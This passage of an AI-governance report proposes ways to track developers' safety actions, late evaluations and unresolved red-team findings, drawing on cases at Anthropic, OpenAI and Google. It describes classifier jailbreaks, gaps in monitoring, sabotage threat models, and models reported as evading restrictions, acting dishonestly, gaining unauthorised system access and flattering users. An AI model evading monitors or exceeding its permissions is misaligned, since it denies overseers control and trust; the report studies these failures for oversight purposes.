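The company also publishes a roadmap of dated goals, which it describes as public goals rather than hard commitments.

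Developers have some reason to be vague. They cannot know which protections a future model will need, and a precise promise can be expensive to break. Stelling and colleagues note that California's law SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework. But precise promises let outsiders notice failures. xAI had committed to sharing evaluation results, so the researchers could point out that it released Grok 4 without a model card.

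An internal register can be more exact than the public document. Staff can copy the public wording into the entry and add what they think it requires and by when. If they cannot agree on a meaning, the first safety action is to define one, with an owner and a due date. Promises that staff cannot make specific belong on a separate list so that they do not distort the overdue count.

### What an entry records

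An entry needs enough detail for someone outside the team to judge whether the work is late and how much the delay matters. The following entry is invented.

| Field | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Source | Internal red-team finding, 4 May |
| Action | Retrain the biology classifier to catch harmful requests split across several messages |
| Hazard | A user gets help with making a biological weapon |
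| Safeguard affected | Classifier that blocks biological-weapons requests, on all public products |
| Safety-critical | Yes. The case for releasing the model relies on this classifier |
| Severity | Critical. The attack worked in 14 of 20 attempts and needs no special skill |
| Owner | A named engineer on the classifier team |
| Original due date | 1 June |
| Current due date | 22 June, after one deferral approved on 27 May |
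| Interim protection | A second, slower classifier reads whole conversations and blocks suspect ones |
| Evidence needed for closure | The red team makes 300 varied attempts on the live system and none succeeds |
| Status | Open |

On 10 June, a register that had overwritten the original due date would show nothing wrong.

Severity and safety-critical status are separate fields because severity describes the defect and safety-critical status describes how much depends on the work. A spelling mistake in the classifier's error message is a trivial defect in a critical safeguard, and it should not get the same priority as a working attack.

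Whoever records a safety action should also specify the evidence needed to close it, before anyone is under pressure to call the work finished. For an attack, 300 failed attempts in a row are good evidence that the success rate is below 1 percent, because an attack that still worked 1 percent of the time would have only about a 5 percent chance (0.99 to the power of 300) of failing every time. The calculation assumes independent attempts, so the red team has to vary them, and it covers only this kind of attack.

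If an entry comes from a published policy, the source field should quote the wording and give the version. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, early versions of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026 and revised it four more times by July. One of the revisions listed in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August changed the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons from AI that could "significantly help" people make them to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. A test that staff planned under the old wording may not show whether a model meets the new threshold.

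### Deciding which actions are safety-critical

An action should count as safety-critical if the developer's argument that a model is safe enough to use depends on that action. This rule is a proposal, not an industry standard. It uses the safety argument rather than existing labels because labels can be wrong, as they were at Texas City, where the level instruments were not listed as safety-critical.

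Anthropic's first *Risk Report* (February 2026) contains the kind of argument that the rule needs. Anthropic described eight ways a model might sabotage important work, such as by poisoning the training data of later models. It rated the contribution of its monitoring and related safeguards to reducing these risks as moderate for five, weak for three and strong for none. It also wrote that no single safeguard gave very strong assurance, but that the safeguards together would probably catch a model that attempted many acts of sabotage.

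When several safeguards protect against the same risk, a manager can say that one is not critical because the others remain, then repeat this reasoning for each until none is on the list of critical safeguards. To prevent this, a developer can treat every safeguard named in its safety argument as critical by default. Anyone who wants to exempt one should have to show in writing that the safety argument still holds without it and any others already exempted.

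Collecting missing evidence can be as critical as repairing a safeguard. Anthropic's argument also relied on the limited abilities of its model Claude Opus 4.6, but the model had reached the ceiling of most of the company's automated tests of AI research ability. The company based its conclusion mainly on a survey in which none of 16 staff thought the model could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Building a harder test would be safety-critical because the argument depends on the result.

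### Checking the register for omissions

Sorting entries by importance does not reveal work that nobody has entered. A reviewer can find this work by taking each safeguard in the risk argument and asking where it has to operate, what shows that it works, and what its known gaps are. Each gap should lead to an open action or a recorded risk acceptance.

Anthropic's February report gives enough detail to try this from outside.

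| Safeguard | Gap that Anthropic disclosed | Entry to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Staff report worrying behaviour by models | Anthropic had made only a modest effort to check how reliable these reports were | Stage some bad behaviour and count how often staff report it |
| Automatic monitors read a sample of internal use | The monitors did not cover every internal system | List the uncovered systems, then extend the monitors or accept the risk |
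| The same monitors | Anthropic had not tested them from end to end | Run such a test, from the bad act to the human response |

Anthropic may already have been tracking all three. Gaps that the risk argument leaves out are harder to find. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes one such gap. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rated and tested its models. About 50,000 people had access. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging.

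When Anthropic later searched the conversations, it found no clearly concerning misuse. But its February report had not considered those platforms as a source of risk, and the company has since raised its assessment of the risk at that time from very low to low.

A reviewer who had read only the February report would have missed this gap. Asking where the classifier had to operate could have exposed it, but only if the reviewer had taken the list of places from sources other than the report or the classifier's logs. Access accounts and computing bills would show that contractors were using the models, and comparing those records with the places where the classifier ran would reveal the missing platform.

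Anthropic's search for cybersecurity incidents had a similar problem. The company scanned about 141,000 test transcripts and reported three incidents, but it missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff found the set in August while assembling material for METR, an outside organization, and it contained a fourth incident. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

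Developers can also use a model to look for omissions. The Next Web reports that Anthropic gave its Mythos 5 model access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether a draft of the August report left anything out. In 24 minutes the model produced several criticisms, including that a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly. This check is quick enough to repeat every month, but a developer should not rely on it alone when the model reviews claims about its own safety.

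### Calendar deadlines and event deadlines

A safety action can have a calendar deadline, such as 1 June, or an event deadline, such as "before external release" or "before internal use". Calendar deadlines suit recurring work and repairs to models already in use, because no upcoming event would force anyone to finish. Event deadlines suit tests and protections that are of little use unless they are completed before the event.

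| Kind of action | Suitable deadline |
|---|---|
| Evaluation of dangerous capabilities | Before internal use, and again before external release if the model has changed |
| Monitoring for sabotage by the model | Before internal use |
| Test of a misuse classifier | Before anyone outside the company's own staff gets access, including contractors |
| Repair of a weakness in a model already in use | A date counted from the day of discovery |
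| Repeat test of a safeguard | A fixed interval or the next major change, whichever comes first |
| Long security or research project | Dates for the whole project and for each stage |
| Reply to an official | The date in the request |

The obvious deadline for most tests, "before external release", can be too late. Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 internally before releasing it and expected a substantial share of the sabotage risk to come from internal use. Outsiders may also use a model without any public release, as with the contractor platforms. Whoever sets an event deadline should therefore specify who is about to get access.

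Event deadlines also give poor warning on their own, because a test due "before external release" does not become overdue until the release has happened. Each action with an event deadline therefore also needs a calendar date, early enough to leave time for fixing any problems it finds. If the developer moves the release earlier, the calendar date has to move earlier too.

Some deadlines combine an event with a number of days. Under Anthropic's policy, the company has 30 days to publish an analysis after determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed publicly. Because the 30 days start with the company's own determination, a slow decision delays the deadline without making anything overdue. Also recording the date of the first relevant test result would show how long the decision took.

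The safest rule for recurring evaluations combines a time limit with a measure of change. Naver's framework calls for an evaluation every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold, and Stelling and colleagues gave it 90 percent for evaluation frequency. They gave version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework full marks for specifying both a time interval and an increase in computing power. Seven of the twelve developers scored 10 percent or less. METR found that nine frameworks contain provisions on timing, which is compatible with those scores because a framework can mention when to evaluate without committing to a regular schedule.

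### Deferring an action

Some safety actions will be late for good reasons, so a developer needs a way to move a due date without hiding the delay. The procedure proposed below requires a decision before the due date, as the pressure-vessel code API 510 does.

1. The owner writes down why the work will be late and what could go wrong in the meantime.
2. The owner puts an interim protection in place and records evidence that it works.
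3. Someone outside the product team, with no responsibility for meeting the release date, approves or refuses the deferral.
4. The approver sets a new due date, and the original stays in the register. The extension may not be longer than the time first allowed.
5. A second deferral needs a senior executive's approval, and there is no third. The developer must then finish the work, restrict or withdraw the model, or record a risk acceptance in the executive's name.

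In the invented entry, the engineer had 28 days to fix the classifier and received 21 more. API 510 lets an inspector acting alone extend an interval by at most 10 percent. That would have added less than three days, which is too short to retrain and test a classifier. But without any limit on length, an owner could get around the limit on repeat extensions by using one very long extension.

Deferring an event deadline is more serious. If a test is due before external release, moving it past the release lets the public use the model before the test result is known. The approver should refuse the deferral unless someone has rewritten the risk argument so that it no longer relies on that test, and the people who approve the release have accepted the new version.

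An action with an approved extension should still be counted. The two most popular indicators in CCPS's survey count past-due actions together with those that have an approved extension. This makes extensions harder to abuse, although managers will also want to see the two numbers separately.

The third step may be the hardest for many developers, because it needs someone with the authority to refuse a deferral. Stelling and colleagues gave developers a median score of zero for having an executive in charge of risk, and only Anthropic described such a role in detail. Its Responsible Scaling Officer oversees how the company carries out its scaling policy, but also approves decisions to deploy models. An officer with both duties may be reluctant to refuse a deferral when refusing would delay a release, so a developer with a similar role should consider having someone else decide on deferrals.

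## Measuring late pre-deployment evaluations

A pre-deployment evaluation is late if anyone starts using a model before the developer has finished that evaluation on the version in use. "Finished" means the whole planned test has run and whoever approves the release has received the result, since a result they haven't received cannot affect their decision. Developers have no common definition, so this one is a proposal. Critics also use "late" for a system card that comes out after the model, which is a different problem.

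| Problem | What the developer did | What is unknown at release | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing test | Released the model without running the test | Whether the model has the ability or weakness | Share of required evaluations finished on the released version |
| Outdated test | Tested only an earlier version | Whether later training changed the result | The same share |
| Shortened test | Stopped early, or gave testers less time than planned | What the rest of the test would have found | Testing days planned and used |
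| Late report | Finished the test in time but published the result afterwards | Nothing inside the company, but outsiders lack the result | Days from release to system card |

Missing, outdated and shortened tests leave part of the risk unexamined, whereas a late report only delays the publication of a result the developer already has. Outsiders often can't tell which of these has happened. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, Transformer pointed out that nobody outside the company could know whether Google had run any safety evaluations. A long wait for a system card is therefore a good reason to ask questions, but weak evidence that the developer skipped a test.

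### Three measures

A hypothetical model has twelve required evaluations. By release day, the developer has finished eight on the released version, run two only on a version from three weeks earlier, stopped one halfway and never started the last. The share finished on the released version is 8 out of 12, or 67 percent. The twelve must come from a list the developer fixed before testing began, because otherwise dropping a difficult test would raise this share.

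Some required tests may not exist yet. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI rated as highly capable in cybersecurity, and that rating appeared to require safeguards against misaligned behaviour. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only if the model could also work autonomously over long periods, which OpenAI had no robust way to evaluate. When the need for a safeguard depends on a test that nobody can run, the test should stay on the list of required tests and count as missing.

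The count of testing days should start when testers receive the version the developer intends to release and stop when someone decides to release it. If the plan allowed 20 days and the testers had 8, they had 40 percent of the planned time. The developer should write the plan before it picks a release date, or it will shorten the plan to fit the date.

Days from release to system card is the easiest measure for outsiders to calculate, but they have to decide which release and which report to use. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 as an early version. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) followed on 16 April, 22 days later. In the card, Google promised a detailed technical report only after the 2.5 series became generally available. A longer report appeared in late June, about three months after launch. Counting from general availability would have made either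 delay look shorter, although people had been using the model since March. The count should start when anyone outside the developer's staff first gets access, whatever the developer calls the version.

### Internal use as a release of its own

A developer's staff often use a model before its public release, usually for weeks or months, according to Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. A model inclined to sabotage could do harm in that time.

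First internal use should therefore have its own release date, list of required evaluations, and measure of the share of those evaluations finished by that date. The list can be shorter than the one for public release, because tests of misuse by outsiders can wait until outsiders have access.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is a well-documented example. According to its system card, staff could use earlier models as soon as Anthropic judged them ready, based on tests run during training. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic added a 24-hour check before the model could act as an agent in internal tools. A team of alignment, interpretability and security staff ran about a dozen lightweight sets of tests in parallel, including attempts to get the model to steal its own weights and a replay of a week of real coding requests. They found no sign of coherent misaligned goals, and Anthropic opened the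 model to internal use on 24 February 2026.

The check missed the most concerning behaviour, which emerged only later, while staff were using the model under monitoring. Anthropic said the check had missed it because the testers had not put the model through enough long tasks, the short window had encouraged them to look for blatant failures, and many of the worst behaviours were rare.

Detecting rare behaviour takes many responses as well as time. Through monitoring, Anthropic later found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01 percent of the model's responses. At exactly that rate, testers would need about 30,000 independent responses for a 95 percent chance of seeing one attempt. They would need about 1.5 million to have the same chance of seeing the clearly dishonest behaviour that the company found in fewer than 0.0002 percent of responses. A one-day test could produce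 that many responses only if testers automated it, and the responses would also have to resemble real work.

Internal use creates risk, but it is also one of the better ways to find it. Banning all internal use until every test is complete would remove some of the evidence. A more practical rule is to allow a small, closely monitored trial first and require the remaining evaluations before wider use. Anthropic did something similar with a later model, first using it in places with better controls, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's August report. The review before that internal deployment was still much shorter than one for a public release, and its evidence came mostly or entirely from earlier versions. Tests of earlier versions are outdated under the definition above, even if waiting for new ones would have been expensive.

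A register limited to public releases would also miss any late evaluation of that later model, which Anthropic calls Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that staff used the model heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, but that the company had no plans to release it. Anthropic's risk reports cover models that it runs only internally, so the publication date of the first risk report to discuss such a model can be used in place of a system card date.

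Temporary permission to deploy a model also needs a deadline. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of its safety targets, includes a plan for auditing whether models behave as intended. Under the plan, the Responsible Scaling Officer "can (and usually will)" allow temporary internal deployment before the audit is complete. The company then had to finish the audit and seek a second approval "within a reasonable period of time". Anthropic retired the goal in October 2026, so the plan may not match its current practice.

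A reasonable period has no definite end, so a developer that grants this kind of permission should enter the unfinished audit in its action register the same day, with a date by which staff must stop using the model if the audit is still open. It should also report how many days each model was in internal use before its audit was complete. If the officer usually grants permission, that figure will be above zero for most models, so the useful signal is whether it grows.

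Outside assessments can help, but their schedule may not match the developer's. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (METR, 2026) describes METR's pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The assessment window closed on 16 March. A model that entered internal use the next day would have to wait for another round, unless the developer ran its own check first.

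### Documented cases

The table below lists cases in which a developer finished an evaluation late, published a report late, or relied on an earlier model's tests. A dash means that the public sources cited here do not establish the lag or the explanation.

| Case | Release date | Report date | Lag | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's regular evaluations, 2024 | None; the tests were due every three months | Disclosed 15 October 2024 | Tests finished 3 days late | The extra time improved the tests |
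| OpenAI deep research | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 23 days | — |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 days | Google had tested the model before release, and the report was "forthcoming" |
| OpenAI GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None at release, and none planned | No end date | It was "not a frontier model" |
| xAI Grok 4 | July 2025 | None at release | — | — |
| Google Gemini 3 Deep Think update | 12 February 2026 | About 19 February 2026, for Gemini 3.1 Pro | About 7 days | Tests of Gemini 3 Pro still applied |
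| Anthropic Claude Mythos Preview | Staff: 24 February 2026. First partners: weeks before 7 April | 7 April 2026 | 42 days from internal use, and some weeks from partner access | Anthropic appears to have treated 7 April as the release |

The 2024 case is the only one in the table in which the developer openly admitted that an evaluation was late, and it is probably the least serious. The disclosure is still on Anthropic's page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026). The company wrote that the three extra days had let staff improve their elicitation, meaning the techniques that draw out a model's full ability. It also admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. This is arguably worse than the delay, because a weak test can miss a dangerous ability even if it finishes on time.

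Anthropic responded by extending the interval from three months to six, to avoid rushed tests. The reason is sensible, but the same work would not have been late under the new rule. Lateness in the years before and after the change can be compared only if both are calculated against the same interval.

Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro was late, but its tests may not have been. Google told Fortune (2025) on 2 April that it had completed its tests before release, but a week later it still had not published a model card. When it did, an AI governance expert called the card "meager" (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). British lawmakers later accused Google DeepMind of a breach of trust over the delay. The company replied that the UK AI Security Institute and other outsiders had tested the model, Fortune (2025) reported in August. Both sides could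 be right, since a developer can run all its tests and still break a promise to publish the results.

OpenAI's deep research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, had a delay similar to Gemini's. Fortune reported that its system card arrived weeks after the launch. An outsider can't judge from either lag whether the tests were thorough. GPT-4.1 differs because OpenAI never promised a report for it. AllSides (2025) reported the company's statement that the model was not at the frontier and did not need a separate system card. A developer should record this as an exemption, with the reason and the name of the person who approved it, and keep it out of the average lag. Counting exemptions as zero days would lower the average whenever the developer decided not to report.

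The Deep Think case is more worrying because Google may have relied on an outdated safety evaluation. Deep Think is a mode in which Gemini spends longer reasoning. The update scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's safety framework calls for a new evaluation after a material increase in performance. When Gallagher asked whether Google had published one, a spokesperson said that the update ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the model's existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had done further safety tests before launch.

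A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model since the update, so people used an unannounced frontier model for that week. The timing and the jump in scores make this plausible but do not prove it. If the additional tests covered the same risks as the full evaluation, this was a late report; otherwise, the public was using a model with missing or outdated tests. A register of which version each test used would make this quick to check.

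The dispute over Mythos Preview is about what counts as release. Anthropic's policy required it to publish a discussion of how a significantly more capable model changed its risk assessment when it "publicly deployed" that model. Anthropic published the discussion on 7 April, the day it announced Mythos Preview, but several launch partners had already been using the model for weeks. *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos*, a blog post on the episode, argues that the timing probably breached the policy, because the policy never defines public deployment and nothing obvious separates the early partners from those who got access later. The post treats the claim that Anthropic also missed its 30-day deadline for internal models as less certain, and says the details matter mainly as a sign of whether the company can follow a checklist.

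Because even a small delay can matter, a developer should record three dates for every model: first use by staff, first access for anyone outside, and general availability. Mythos Preview's system card came out 42 days after staff first used the model. This was not itself a breach, because the company did not have to publish a system card for internal use.

These cases can't show which developer is late most often. Journalists and campaigners scrutinize famous models most, and Anthropic appears partly because it publishes more about its own mistakes. A developer that disclosed nothing about internal use could have no entries.

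### Shorter test periods

The best-known evidence of shortened testing is an April 2025 Financial Times report about OpenAI. According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), the report cited eight people familiar with the matter, who said that staff and outside groups had recently had only days to evaluate new models. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) summarised the change as a cut from months to days. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* reported that some testers had less than a week, whereas testers of GPT-4 had six months in 2023. One current tester called the change reckless.

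All of these accounts go back to the same Financial Times report, so they count as one piece of evidence. The report has eight sources, a good number for a news story, but it does not give the planned and actual number of testing days for each model. OpenAI defended its use of automated tools and its testing of "near final" versions. Automation may well save time, but testing a near-final version is harder to accept without more detail, because the result is outdated if the company then trains the model further.

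When Obsolete asked OpenAI about the story, a spokesperson pointed to the company's updated safety framework. A former employee told the same publication that information about safety procedures was so divided up that they "could never really tell what we had promised, if we had done it". If that was typical, staff would have struggled to count late evaluations.

More recent evidence of time pressure comes from Anthropic. The company wrote in its archived goals that interpretability work, which examines a model's internal workings, risked taking longer than the time before a new model's release. In the Mythos Preview system card, it wrote that it had discovered oversights late in its evaluation process, which had put it at risk of underestimating the model's capabilities. If staff find a mistake on the last planned day and the schedule has no slack, they must either delay the release to repeat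 the test or accept a doubtful result.

But fewer days do not always mean less testing. In October 2026, Anthropic reported on an automated system that looks for ways past its biological-weapons classifiers. The company compared the system with people who had competed for rewards, using the same eight questions and three generations of classifier. The system matched or beat the best human attempt in all 24 comparisons. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the human contests had taken weeks to months. If a developer replaced those contests with the automated system, its testing days would fall sharply even though its testing might have improved.

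Testing days should therefore appear next to a measure of how much of the planned test ran, such as the number of attempts or the hours of simulated work. If both fall, the test got shorter, but if only the days fall, the team may just have worked faster. Automation also helps less with some risks than others. Anthropic's system searched for a known kind of failure, so its success does not mean that a day is enough to discover unexpected behaviour in long tasks. The company's own 24-hour check of Mythos Preview was not long enough to discover such behaviour.

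### When an earlier test still applies

Developers often reply that a new version differs so little from the last that the old results still hold, and sometimes they will be right. Training may produce many versions of a model, and repeating every evaluation on each would take time away from better tests. Anthropic evaluates several versions and looks at trends across them as well as at the release candidates. The Mythos Preview system card reports results for the final version unless it states otherwise, so readers can see where Anthropic relied on another version.

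The strength of the reply depends on the evidence about the particular change. OpenAI argued that GPT-4.1 did not add new modalities, such as a new kind of input, or new ways of interacting with the model. That is relevant to whether the model creates a new type of risk, but a model can become easier to misuse without gaining a new kind of input. According to CyberScoop, SplxAI, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, found GPT-4.1 three times as likely as its predecessor to bypass safeguards and allow deliberate misuse. SplxAI sells such tests, and its result concerns misuse rather than the most dangerous capabilities, but it is still a reason not to assume that safeguard results carry over from one model to the next.

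Better evidence would start with a description of what changed. Correcting a spelling error in a model's instructions should require less retesting than another round of training. The developer should also show how close the earlier version came to the threshold for stronger protection. A modest improvement probably won't matter if that version failed nearly every step of a dangerous task, but could cross the threshold if it narrowly missed. The developer should not rely on old capability results after a large jump on general tests, like the one for Deep Think.

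The most direct evidence is a short repeat of the original test on the new version, but it has to be large enough to detect a change that matters. Suppose the old version complied with 2 percent of harmful requests and the new one complies with 6 percent, the same threefold increase that SplxAI reported. With 50 requests, a tester would expect about one failure from the old version and three from the new. The old version would produce three or more by chance about 8 percent of the time, so the repeat could easily be inconclusive. With 400 requests, the expected numbers are 8 and 24, and the old version would almost never produce 24 by chance. The tester again has to vary the requests, because 400 rewordings of one request would not be enough.

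Before the developer knows how the new version performs, it should set the rule for reusing results. The rule might allow reuse only if nobody has retrained the model, its score on general tests has risen by no more than a fixed amount, and the short repeat shows no meaningful increase in failures. Someone not responsible for the release date should check whether the new version meets these conditions.

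Developers should count reused results separately. In the invented example, the developer had finished eight of the twelve evaluations on the released version and two only on an earlier one. If it has good evidence for reusing one of those two, it should report eight finished, one reused and three late. Counting the reused result as finished would raise the share finished from 67 to 75 percent and hide that the decision to release relied partly on a judgement about how little the model had changed.

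## Measuring unresolved findings from red teams and outside reviewers

A developer can finish every evaluation on time and still release a model with the weaknesses those evaluations found. Unresolved findings are harder to count than late tests, because a fix to a model can look complete when it isn't. The count also depends on how hard the testers searched.

### From report to closure

The invented register entry for the biology classifier, which missed harmful requests split across several messages, shows the steps.

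| Date | Step | Status afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 4 May | The red team reports the attack, which worked in 14 of 20 attempts | Open |
| 5 May | Someone outside the classifier team reproduces it and rates it critical | Open |
| 27 May | The approver moves the due date from 1 June to 22 June | Open |
| 18 June | The engineer puts a retrained classifier into use | Fixed, not verified |
| 20 June | The red team makes 300 new attempts, and 9 succeed | Open |
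| 1 July | A second repair goes into use | Fixed, not verified |
| 3 July | Another 300 new attempts all fail | Verified closure |

If the engineer could have closed the finding on 18 June, the register would have shown a repair finished four days early. The repair actually took until 3 July, 11 days after the current due date and 32 days after the original one. The backlog should therefore include findings marked "fixed, not verified".

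The other way to close a finding is risk acceptance. An executive might decide that a fix would block too much legitimate research and accept the weakness instead. That decision should expire when the developer releases a more capable model, because the same gap in a classifier matters more when the model behind it can supply more information.

The measure also needs a rule for rating the severity of each finding. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic worried most about jailbreaks that work on many different harmful requests and leave the model's answers accurate and detailed. It expected a non-expert building a biological weapon to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so an attack that works only briefly or degrades the answers is less useful.

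The company said that its speed of response depends on whether the jailbreak is public, how good it is, what the repair would cost, and how the repair would affect legitimate users. Only the first two factors describe danger, so a developer should rate severity on those alone and consider cost when someone asks for a deferral. Otherwise, expensive repairs may end up with low severity ratings.

### Why a repair is hard to confirm

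A weakness in a model is a tendency to respond badly to a whole range of inputs, and the red team has seen only a few of them. An engineer can train a classifier to recognise those few and leave the rest of the weakness in place. A crack in a pipe is easier to fix and check because it is in one place, so a welder can replace that length of pipe and an inspector can examine the new one.

Suppose a repair cuts an attack's success rate from 70 percent to 5 percent. If the red team makes only 20 independent attempts, there is about a 36 percent chance (0.95 to the power of 20) that all of them will fail and the weakness will seem fixed. With 300 attempts, the chance of missing it is less than one in a million. Repeating the original 20 attempts would be weaker evidence than making 20 new ones, because the engineer may have trained the classifier on the originals.

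According to Anthropic, many jailbreaks exploit overlapping weaknesses, so a repair aimed at a known jailbreak may also block undiscovered ones. This overlap complicates the count of unresolved findings, because ten reports may have one cause. The register can link all ten to a single repair, but the red team should still retest each of them, since the repair may stop only seven.

Behavioural weaknesses are the hardest findings to close. After its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic blamed poor operational security and two traits of the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. It had already described both traits in earlier system cards. Training may make such behaviour rarer without eliminating it, and the improvement may not carry over to the next model, which goes through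 its own training. A developer should therefore record how often each model shows the behaviour and keep the finding open until the rate falls below a stated target.

A repair also has to reach every place where people use the model, and a retest can confirm it only in the places the retest covers. Anthropic's February report describes regular tests that send identical prompts through Amazon's cloud, Google's cloud and the company's own service to check that the classifiers block the same content on all three. By then, the classifiers had been off on Anthropic's contractor platforms for about nine months.

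### Closing a finding by retest

Anthropic already does something close to a proper retest for large changes. Before it puts a significantly altered classifier into use, it runs a dedicated bug bounty, which pays outsiders for each weakness they report. A developer could extend the idea to individual findings by closing a critical one only when all of these conditions hold:

- Someone other than the engineer who made the repair has devised new attempts, with at least as much time and access as the original testers had.
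- The success rate is below a target that the developer set when it recorded the finding.
- The retest used the version now in service, in every place where the safeguard has to work.
- Legitimate requests still get through at an acceptable rate, since a classifier that blocks everything would pass any attack test.
- The successful attacks have joined a collection that staff rerun, with new variations, on each later model.

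The right target for the attack success rate depends on the harm. At 1 percent, someone who needed 40 useful answers would have to make about 4,000 attempts, which gives the developer many chances to notice. That rate may be tolerable for a project that requires months of help, but it is far too high for an attack that has to work only once, such as tricking an AI agent into sending out a company's passwords. Anthropic says it is unsure whether a single session could give a would-be weapon maker a usable plan. If it could, 1 percent would be hard to justify for biology as well.

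Developers sometimes announce repairs that nobody outside has checked. On 22 October 2026, METR said a trial of OpenAI's internal monitoring system had uncovered several new vulnerabilities, according to a Reuters story in Claims Journal, *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). OpenAI has since said it patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but METR has not evaluated that claim. Unless a separate team at OpenAI has retested the patches, the right status for these vulnerabilities is "fixed, not verified". OpenAI's statement does not cover any vulnerabilities that did not affect production safeguards.

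If a retest fails months after a finding was closed, the developer should reopen that finding instead of recording a new one. The finding keeps its number and original report date, so a weakness first reported in May doesn't look new in November. Staff will disagree about whether an attack uses the old weakness or a different one, and a workable test is whether the earlier repair should have stopped it.

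The number of reopened findings is worth reporting separately, along with the reason each was reopened. If most return after a new model is released, the developer is probably not carrying its fixes over into training. If they return within days on the same model, its retests are too easy. A count of zero is reassuring only if staff have rerun the old attacks.

### Findings open at launch

Some findings never become entries because the testers can't say exactly what is wrong. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic, meaning excessively flattering and agreeable. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company said that some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. But its formal evaluations and a trial with users looked good, and it had no launch test for sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update, began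 withdrawing it three days later, and concluded that launching it had been the wrong decision.

A register can include a finding whose severity is still unknown, so the testers' vague doubts could have been recorded. The first safety action would have been to find out what the testers had noticed, perhaps by having more people hold long conversations with the model. Whoever approved the launch would then have had to wait for the answer or be recorded by name as accepting the risk. The second option is needed because a company that delayed every release over a vague doubt would release very little.

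Anthropic's disclosures about jailbreaks are more specific but still hard to turn into a measure. In February 2026 the company said it had fixed every jailbreak it knew of from its bounty and from outside red teams, except the most recent, which it was working on. Its models were in public use at the time. The public version of the report does not give the total, so readers cannot calculate the share that was fixed. It would be half if there had been two jailbreaks and 95 percent if there had been twenty.

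Anthropic also admitted that these repairs had taken longer than it had hoped. It promised to speed them up and to return to the subject in its next risk report. That promise is an ordinary safety action whose deadline was the next report, published on 14 August. The February report gave no repair times in days, so readers could not judge from it how much improvement to expect.

The company had earlier published a figure close to a limit on exposure time. It expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on no more than one day in every five to ten, or roughly 36 to 73 days a year. By February it knew of no such jailbreak in more than six months. This measure excludes jailbreaks that testers report privately, so the company was doing very well on it even though its repairs were slow.

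Anyone can find a public jailbreak by searching for it, while a private one may be known only to the tester and the developer, which is a reason to treat the two differently. But an attacker can discover the private weakness independently, and the developer may never hear about it. Exposure time should therefore start when the developer learns of a critical defect, whether or not the public knows, and public defects should be shown separately.

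Monitoring also has known gaps. According to thezvi's commentary on the August risk report, a METR staff member attacked Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities, none as severe as those the company already knew about. The blogger at first found this reassuring, then changed his mind. The result may show that Anthropic's own search was thorough, but it also means the company already knew of worse vulnerabilities.

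A system card could report open findings without helping attackers. For each severity level, a small table could give the number of findings reported, repaired and retested, repaired but not retested, still open, and accepted. Anthropic sensibly removes some details about jailbreaks from its public reports for safety reasons, but a total reveals little about how an attack works.

### How search effort changes the count

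The number of findings depends as much on the search as on the model. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic set a goal for its automated system for attacking its biological-weapons classifiers: by 1 January 2027, it should be at least as good at finding jailbreaks as the company's bounty participants combined. Anthropic met the goal on 6 October.

Anthropic compared the system with bounties it had run from 20 April to 11 September. The system won 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied the other, taking a day or two where the bounties took weeks or months. The human competition was serious, since the company had offered up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak and reported in February that more than 100 people took part in a typical month.

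The result is limited as a measurement because Anthropic both designed the comparison and judged the outcome, although it had published the test eight months earlier. The 24 comparisons are not independent, because they share eight questions and one attacking system. Each comparison was between best attempts, so the result does not show how many separate weaknesses either side found.

Even so, a developer that adopted such a system could find in two days what used to take months. Its count of open findings might jump in the first week even if the classifier had not changed. A competitor that ran no search would have no findings to report. Each count therefore needs a note of the effort behind it: the number of attempts, the hours or computing time, the number of people involved, and the safeguards they attacked.

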